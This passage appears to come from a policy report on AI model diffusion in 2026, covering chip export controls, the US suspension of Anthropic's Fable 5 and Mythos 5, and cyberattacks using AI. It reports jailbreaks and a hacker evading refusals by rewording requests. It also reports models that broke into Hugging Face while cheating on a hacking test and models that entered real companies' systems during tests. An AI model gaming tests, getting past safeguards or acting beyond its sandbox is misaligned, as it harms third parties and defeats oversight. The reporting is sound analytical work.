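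Rented chips filled some of the gap. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access to foreign computing power at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, by the end of March 2026. At Cottier and Bye's rate of 0.76 H100s each, these equal about 690,000 H100s, not counting 600,000 of an older, weaker chip. If both estimates are sound, foreign data centers gave Chinese companies more computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei had sold. The November rule could therefore matter more than several of its predecessors, although some of the rented power may run recommendation systems, which the rule exempts.

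The companies apparently expect the restrictions to slow their releases. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all access to overseas computing, The Business Times reported. The new restrictions could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The sources were anonymous, and the Moonshot estimate assumes a complete cutoff, which had not happened.

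Doubling the interval between releases from six months to a year would put people who rely on Moonshot's weights only about three months further behind on average, provided that each new model came as close to the frontier as before. The average age of the newest model would rise from three months to six. Users would fall behind by less if other companies kept publishing on schedule.

Developers can also respond by using their chips more efficiently. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. GO-Science's 2023 scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI" anticipated this response to a chip shortage, but attributed it to open-source researchers rather than large Chinese companies.

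Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that export controls fail to achieve their aims, impose serious costs, and should end. The releases since R1 show that the controls did not stop China from producing strong models, which was one of their aims. But the controls may still have slowed China down, because without them Chinese companies would have had far more computing power and might have published better models sooner. The evidence supports a delay more than either success or failure. That delay applies only to making new models, since hobbyists can modify small published ones without controlled chips.

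### Before and after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. A license could make a real difference only before publication, when it could apply to the sale of chips, the rental of computing power, access to a teacher model, or the release itself. The US government has influence over the first three, but the release of a Chinese company's model is largely up to the Chinese government.

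Some American officials wanted to restrict Chinese open models after their publication. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, they suggested that they were about to impose export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation, and the industry campaigned against it. Such restrictions would mainly bind American businesses that obey the law. Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea", though it wants developers of open models to meet the same risk-reduction requirements as others. An essay in Just Security warns that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would probably not slow China, and would lead more of the world to build on Chinese models.

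China's government has moved toward controlling the release of models. On October 16, 2026, it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The additions include technologies for large models, agents and computing clusters. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* reports that the draft would ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), published by the state media outlet Global Times, adds that the ban would cover agents that serve national defense or critical infrastructure, and quotes analysts who consider such updates necessary to keep core technologies from leaking abroad.

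Technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls could therefore affect the supply of future models, but not R1, the published Qwen models or the modified versions people have already made from them.

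The draft rules do not cover foreign use of a Chinese model through a website, app or API. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that Beijing distinguishes between using a service and receiving the technology behind it. A strict version of these rules would therefore give Chinese companies a reason to keep their weights private and sell access instead, as most American companies do.

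Beijing had not chosen a strict version by December. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reported that the proposal came while China and the United States were making progress in talks on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of dangerous incidents. Within a week, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration process and could release models openly and license them abroad.

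## The June 2026 order against Anthropic and the open models that followed

The chip controls tightened over four years. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same body of law to take two American AI models off the market in a single evening.

### From Mythos Preview to an executive order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its skill at hacking. Its Project Glasswing program let selected organizations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice.

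Anthropic made this decision voluntarily, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, but this time government action soon followed. By early May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). It planned a signing ceremony for an executive order that month but canceled it a few hours beforehand. Lawfare reports that phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders apparently prompted the cancellation. Some critics feared that a voluntary review could turn into licensing. On June 2, twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a version that cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30.

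The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

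### The directive of June 12

A week after the order, Anthropic launched two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to also block many harmless requests, so that a harmful request worded slightly more cleverly would still be blocked.

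Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models for its own customers, then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, and gave no details of the security concern. It barred all foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, from using both models. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

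| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs the executive order |
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic shuts them off worldwide |
| June 13 | The Chinese company Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers |
| June 16 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| June 26 | The government lets some American organizations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
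| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

The legal basis was weak. US export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". But the Bureau of Industry and Security holds that potential access alone is not a release, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains. Commerce probably could not have put the models on its list of controlled items either, because the only category planned for model weights came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had abandoned in 2025.

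The directive fits Duettmann and colleagues' prediction that the executive branch would act through existing policies. Congress had no part in the directive, and officials used a law written for other purposes.

### Z.ai's release and Anthropic's return

Sources differ on when GLM-5.2 appeared because Z.ai released it twice. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service got the model on June 13, and the full weights followed on June 16 (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Z.ai's release notes also give June 16. For diffusion, June 16 is the date that matters, because Z.ai could have withdrawn the model until then. The weights came with a license that lets anyone use, change and sell them.

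The directive cannot have caused Z.ai to build GLM-5.2, because a model with 753 billion parameters takes much longer than a day to train. At most it affected the timing of the release, though it did help publicize the model. Tom's Hardware reported that Z.ai's share price rose by as much as 42 percent on June 22, while Fable 5 was still unavailable.

Few hobbyists could run the full GLM-5.2 model at home. Its files take up 1.5 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware notes that running them requires a company's cluster of processors or an expensive workstation. But the day after the release, Willison could choose among nine businesses offering access to it. Most people who used GLM-5.2 in its first days therefore probably depended on an intermediary, as many users of smaller altered models do.

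Anthropic spent the same weeks negotiating. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the license requirement after the company agreed to security commitments.

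### What the government found in GLM-5.2

Many people in Silicon Valley thought GLM-5.2 had nearly caught up with the best American models. Z.ai rated its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's most capable models for the general public before Fable. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*.

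The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a less flattering conclusion. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, rates the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. But the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and its hacking ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind closed models overall and about four months behind in hacking.

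CAISI ran the open-weight models on its own servers and tested the closed ones with their outside filters switched off, to measure what each could do at its best. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| Solving difficult hacking puzzles | 39 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
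| Rewriting a program in another language | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| Olympiad-style science questions | 75 | 80 | 79 | 83 |
| Advanced high school mathematics | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

The mathematics scores help explain the excitement, because GLM-5.2 looks equal to the leading models on tests where they all score almost perfectly. It was much weaker at rewriting programs, which CAISI measures with a private test so that developers cannot train on it. It trailed Mythos Preview most at turning a known flaw into a working attack. Finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills, so CAISI's results do not necessarily contradict those of Graphistry and Semgrep.

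CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. The department could have benefited from a finding that American models were still ahead, but it could equally have used an alarming report on China to justify new restrictions. CAISI published its methods and error margins, and reproduced some of Z.ai's own scores to check its setup.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. However, it never refused during ten long tasks that involved developing an exploit.

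### Whether the order was pointless

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did not equal Mythos Preview, let alone its successors, and was worse at hacking than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which Americans and foreigners could use throughout the ban. These findings refute some people's argument that the order was pointless because China gave away an equal model within days.

A better argument is that other models could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, asked in an interview with Tech Policy Press why the jailbreak had caused such alarm if many public models could do these things. Anthropic had an obvious interest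 in this result, but the government could check its claim. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

Officials may have feared that someone would soon find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks most of a model's dangerous abilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so a universal jailbreak of Fable could have given the public something close to Mythos. Anthropic expects that people will eventually find universal jailbreaks, though testers had not found one for Fable by the end of June. A short pause to investigate this risk would have been defensible, but the directive went further than necessary by also taking Mythos 5 away from the vetted partners who were using it to repair software. Some American partners got it back after two weeks, and foreign partners waited longer.

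Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which could help with the next dispute. It would measure how far a jailbreak takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily people can learn the technique. The first criterion resembles the "marginal risk" in Commerce's 2024 advice. By that measure, the same jailbreak becomes less serious whenever someone publishes a stronger open-weight model.

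Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, thought the government was fighting an "unwinnable battle". In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), published during the ban, he argues that open-weight models are already good enough for ordinary crime and improving quickly, though he does not claim that they have caught up. He therefore thinks governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 at home.

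His main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker carelessly edited his résumé on a computer he was launching attacks from, which revealed his name and education. He often gave the models only vague instructions, and they worked out how to find and exploit weaknesses. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and insisted that the companies had authorized the work.

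Uren concludes that a model cannot distinguish a criminal from a legitimate tester without information about the user's intentions, and that the same man could now use an open-weight model on his own computer. He wants governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their systems.

This is a strong argument against relying on restrictions permanently, but delay can still help. If attackers get an ability four months after defenders do, defenders have four months to repair their software. Project Glasswing depends on such a delay. The weakness of the June directive was that it withheld Mythos from defenders as well as attackers while open-weight developers kept working.

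The threat in June was also smaller than some people in the debate implied. Jason Baker, a consultant at the security firm GuidePoint, told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak. But he added that much of the AI-made malware researchers had seen in real attacks was not very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

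### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

The next Chinese model, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on August 14, supported Uren's view of where things were heading. According to Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026), it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 but had much more post-training. Some of it was practice at finding software flaws in controlled environments.

In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws, with 84.5 percent against 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78 percent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai wanted a model that could discover flaws but did not set out to improve its attacks this much. Its ability to attack improved because the training rewarded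 any success at exploiting a flaw.

The ExploitBench score is close to the 57 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai's setup may produce slightly higher scores than CAISI's, since GLM-5.2 scored about 24 percent in Z.ai's test and 21 percent in CAISI's. Even so, an open-weight developer seems to have come close to Mythos Preview on this test about four months after Anthropic restricted that model because of its hacking ability.

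Such percentages can make open-weight models look more dangerous than they are, because ExploitBench gives partial credit. In July, the American and British institutes jointly tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, on 41 tasks. It never took full control of the target, which would have meant running code of its own choice. The best closed models, tested without their safeguards, did so in about 20 tasks.

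Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. During that time, customers could use the model through Z.ai's service, and selected security companies got special access in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai planned to use the delay to test and strengthen the safeguards, but acknowledged that it would not be able to control what people did with the weights afterward. Z.ai also said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws in real software, and offered to scan open-source projects for free. GLM-5.2 was the Chinese model that Hugging Face had used to investigate the attack on its systems in July.

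Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably make cyberattacks much worse. OpenAI sells a competing closed model, and weeks earlier its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

Z.ai chose to delay the release by two weeks, although no American agency could have required it to. But two weeks is short compared with the nine months OpenAI took over GPT-2. It is enough time to warn the maintainers of some important programs, but not for most organizations to install the fixes. The extra work also did not make the safeguards robust. Fasano and colleagues could still usually get past them with simple techniques in Anthropic's September tests, and hobbyists soon published altered versions of the model.

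### What Moonshot left out

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit the model's hacking ability itself. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

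Without the filtering, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. The filtering prevented 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. Most of the ability apparently came from material that Moonshot kept, which is plausible because a model that is good at analyzing programs can also find their flaws. This agrees with earlier evidence that filtering works better for biology than for hacking.

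Still, Moonshot's filtering has an advantage over a delay, because it continues to work after publication, even if someone removes the model's refusals. The filtered model also performed well. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and a month later the model led all open-weight models on a general index of ability, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

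Both companies acted while US officials were discussing restrictions on Chinese models and Beijing was considering its own export rules. They may have hoped to avoid regulation or to reassure customers. Developers outside the reach of the June directive took some precautions of their own, though these were much milder than keeping the weights private.

### A licensing system in practice

By the end of June, the Anthropic case no longer looked unique. OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 widely available on June 26, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In GO-Science's "Take-Off" scenario, published the same month, the government and its partners get the best models before the public from 2029. A mild version of this happened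 three years early, with a much shorter wait for the public.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. After June 12, every developer knew what could happen to a company that released a model without the government's approval. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion while Fable 5 was still offline, calling the program a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

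The opposing case is a legal one. An essay in Just Security points out that the executive order creates no mandatory system and that a president could not lawfully create one without authority from Congress. It predicts that courts would quickly stop any attempt. But Anthropic chose to comply with the June order the same day and negotiate, as a business with impatient customers probably will. A rule can therefore be effective for some time even if it would not survive in court.

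Whether this counts as licensing depends partly on the definition. A licensing system normally has published criteria and requires developers to get permission before any release. The text of the June order does not require permission, but OpenAI consulted the government and waited, as a company that needed a license would. The term "licensing" fits large American developers of closed models reasonably well, though the public evidence comes mainly from two cases in one month.

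Many critics object more to how the government used its power than to the power itself. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing, because officials acted after the launch and without agreed thresholds. It was also hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

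Agencies finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for Lawfare, that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether developers could share a covered model with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

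Open-weight models are another gap. The executive order defines a covered model by its hacking ability, so an American model could qualify whether or not its developer planned to publish the weights. But a Chinese developer has no reason to submit its model to the National Security Agency, and the Commerce Department cannot switch off a published copy as it did Fable 5.

On September 2 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

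## Which actors caused harm and which prevented it

The June order was based on a fear of what hackers might do with a very capable model. By late 2026, investigators had documented enough attacks to check which models hackers were using. Most of the well-documented serious attacks used closed models. This is evidence against the view that hobbyists and open weights decided safety outcomes, although several of the attackers were working alone.

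### Which models attackers used

The hacker in Addis Ababa who breached at least 14 companies used Claude and GPT-5.2. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he used copies of Claude's programming tool that he had stolen from other people. After each break-in, Claude wrote a report estimating what the stolen data was worth, and most of the models' refusals came at that stage. The research firm OALABS, which analyzed his logs, found no sign that he made money.

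Another lone hacker took hundreds of millions of citizen records from nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1* reports that this attack also relied on closed models.

State-backed groups also used AI for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting AI espionage* describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to attack about thirty organizations in September 2025 and got into a few of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The Russian group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until it went undetected. In a criminal operation from the same period, people linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters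 broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and does not consider them typical.

Google and OpenAI give less information about which models attackers preferred. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that criminals had probably used AI to build a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, but could not say which one they had used. Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reported that by November both criminals and state-backed groups were running teams of AI agents. Some of these systems study software updates, work out which flaw each update repaired, and build an attack on computers that have not installed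 it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models at different stages, so not every attack can be classed as using open or closed models.

Confirmed attacks with open-weight models are fewer. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, studied a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who let DeepSeek's model choose and attack targets without further instructions. The model found 84 computers running a program with a known flaw, failed to break into the one that looked vulnerable, and moved on to a more widely used program. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 Chinese systems running that program and found three with vulnerable versions, but failed again because they required a login. Working by hand, the same hacker stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems, possibly with some help from OpenAI's Codex. The DeepSeek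 agent then exposed the operation by starting a public file server in the hacker's home folder.

The hacker reached DeepSeek through the company's own service, so the attack did not depend on published weights. OpenAI closed an account that it linked to the same campaign, and DeepSeek could have closed the hacker's account too. Similarly, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that in 2025 the Russian state-backed group APT28 used malware that got its commands from a model on Hugging Face's online service.

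Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of AI logs that attackers left exposed, describes a clearer case of harm through an uncensored model. A Spanish-speaking criminal was looking for flaws in small apps that run inside Telegram. When one model refused to help, the criminal switched to an uncensored one, and the resulting agent went through a list of targets. It copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records from at least one app.

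The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 made the largest claim about open models. Its researchers told Bloomberg (*China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, 2026) that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since adopting AI, and that DeepSeek was popular with them. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, and the groups might have attacked more often even without AI.

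| Attack | Attacker | Models | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 14 companies | One low-skilled hacker | Closed | The owner of a hacked server found his logs |
| Nine Mexican agencies | One hacker | Closed | A security firm investigated |
| About 30 organizations, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Closed | Anthropic noticed the activity |
| More than 20 organizations, mostly European | Russian espionage group | Closed | Anthropic noticed the activity |
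| Software supplier and about 200 customers | Criminals linked to ShinyHunters | Closed | Anthropic noticed the activity |
| Government targets, 2026 | Chinese-linked group | Claude and DeepSeek together | The attackers left a folder open |
| Three data thefts and 11 other break-ins | One hacker in Zhuhai | Mostly DeepSeek, whose own attacks failed | The AI agent exposed the files |
| Telegram apps | One Spanish-speaking criminal | Uncensored, after another model refused | The attacker left logs exposed |
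| At least 85 Taiwanese government accounts | Suspected Chinese-linked group | Unknown | A security firm investigated |

Cyber Security News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (2026) describes the campaign that combined two models. In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) reports that up to eight AI agents worked for four days on the attack on Taiwan. The attackers built their system from two open-source agent frameworks, which are programs that let a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Anthropic also notes that anyone can download frameworks designed for hacking. Small developers may therefore have helped attackers more by publishing such frameworks than by altering model weights.

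### What investigators do not see

These nine attacks are not a random sample. Anthropic can see how customers use Claude, and it publishes reports on some of the misuse it finds. The companies behind Chinese models do not report such incidents, according to Lee, and nobody monitors a model that a criminal runs on private hardware. Several of the other cases became public only because the attackers were careless. Cisco Talos built its study largely on logs left by tools that connect to cloud services, so it was also more likely to find closed models.

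Even a modest difference in detection rates could reverse the result. Nobody has measured these rates, but suppose, for illustration, that investigators notice one in ten serious attacks that use closed models and only one in a hundred that use open ones. The five closed-model attacks in the table would represent 50 attacks, and the two that mainly used open or uncensored models would represent 200.

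Some evidence suggests that attackers preferred closed models anyway. They stole other people's accounts and access keys, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found state-linked groups using software that registers accounts automatically or pools many accounts behind one relay. In February, Google had described an underground service that advertised an independent AI model but secretly ran on commercial ones (Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026)). Attackers would have had little reason to go to this trouble if a free model had worked just as well.

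That preference may not last. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that logging had discouraged attackers from using closed models, because investigators could later read everything they had asked. GLM-5.2 runs on eight Nvidia H200 chips, where no provider can see what it is asked. Saxe expected criminals to start selling access to private copies. Most of the attacks in the table began before GLM-5.2 appeared, so they can't show whether attackers have since switched.

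The leading closed models also stayed ahead of openly available ones in simulated cyberattacks. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multistage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

The evidence so far supports only part of the thesis. Individuals could carry out attacks that once took a skilled team, which is a reason to give decentralized actors more weight. But they mostly used models that large companies ran.

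### Novices and experts

AI helped skilled hackers more than novices. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), an article on the Talos study, reports that experienced hackers used AI to automate the search for unknown flaws, while novices struggled to get beyond building their tools. One novice in the study controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions and got a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic. The software was faulty, and the model increasingly refused to fix it. The hacker in Addis Ababa got further, but he too seems to have had trouble making money from his access.

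In a more controlled comparison, from biology, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without AI models, as reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the other group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

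The trial therefore rules out a dramatic benefit from those models, but not a useful one. Its participants used models from mid-2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. It also tested beginners, while the biological misuse Anthropic reported in September 2026 involved trained people. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked scientists whose work with Claude could have supported biological weapons. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had read Anthropic's report in advance, described them as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The public evidence on biology therefore gives more reason to worry about states and specialists than about hobbyists, at least with the models people had used by then.

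### Break-ins during the laboratories' own tests

Some break-ins in 2026 had no human attacker. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the models exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards for the test.

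Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI admitted five days later that they were its own (Willison, 2026). The models had gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have changed its private source code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. To investigate, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and reconstructed about 17,600 events (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*). Running the model locally kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company. OpenAI paused parts of its testing and added safeguards (*Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models*, 2026).

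Other developers had similar incidents. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests, once by guessing passwords and twice with login details it found in a public repository. It stopped each time after working out that the company was real. Willison notes that Google knew about the break-ins in July but did not disclose them until The Wall Street Journal asked in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models believed they were in a simulation but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta also confirmed a break-in by one of its models.

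Neither hobbyists nor open-weight models helped cause these incidents. The incidents were closer to what scenario writers feared from 2015 to 2022, which was a leading laboratory losing control of a powerful system. However, the damage was small, and the immediate causes were badly isolated tests.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who created the capability | Who spread it | Who did harm | Who reduced harm | How fast |
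|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Two students, then OpenAI | No known serious misuse | OpenAI delayed release, with no clear effect | Public equivalent after 6 months |
| Add-on image models | Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, then hobbyists | Civitai and Hugging Face | Hobbyists and other users | Payment companies, through Civitai | 30 months after Civitai opened |
| Grok's image feature | xAI | X | xAI and users of X | X, under public and government pressure | First limit after 10 days |
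| Altered language models | Meta, Alibaba and others, then hobbyists | Repackagers, Hugging Face and Ollama | Few traced cases | Hugging Face removed some models | No lasting reduction |
| Models covered by the EU AI Act | Developers in many countries | Developers and hosting sites | Various users | European Commission, with no clear effect yet | 5 years from proposal to enforcement |
| Chinese open-weight models | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai | The developers and hosting sites | Criminals and state-linked hackers | US chip controls probably delayed new models | R1 appeared 27 months after the first controls |
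| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic | No known attackers | Commerce Department and Anthropic, with no known attack prevented | Offline the same day, back after 19 days |
| Recorded hacking | Mostly Anthropic and OpenAI | The developers' services and account resellers | Individuals, criminal groups and states | Developers closed accounts | Often after the break-in |
| Laboratory test break-ins | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | Nobody | The developers, through badly isolated tests | Hugging Face, in OpenAI's case | Cause public after 5 days, in OpenAI's case |

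Many of these actors were replaceable. Another group would probably have published a copy of GPT-2 if the two students had not, and no single uploader on Civitai mattered much. The developer whose program automated the removal of refusals mattered more, but people were already making altered models without it. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai would have kept releasing models if DeepSeek had stopped.

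The Zhuhai hacker would have stolen the same data without DeepSeek, because the model's own attacks failed. The man in Addis Ababa depended on AI because he lacked the skill to do the work himself. Without Claude, he could have tried another company's model, but the open-weight models of the time would have been less capable.

A few actors were much harder to replace, including xAI in the Grok affair. Without OpenAI's test, nobody would have broken into Hugging Face in that way. If the payment companies had done nothing, Civitai would probably have kept hosting models of real people.

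The effects of government action are harder to determine. Without the chip controls, Chinese developers would probably have published stronger models sooner. It is difficult to name an open-weight release that the EU AI Act changed. If the Commerce Department had left Anthropic alone in June, Fable 5 would have stayed online with its old safeguards.

### States were overrated

The record on diffusion supports this reading most strongly. No government stopped LLaMA, R1 or GLM-5.2 from reaching the public, and none could withdraw them afterward. Hobbyists had almost no legal duties when they altered models. The US government did act quickly against two models, Fable and Mythos, but neither appears in any known attack. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with either model up to August 2026, which it attributes to their safeguards.

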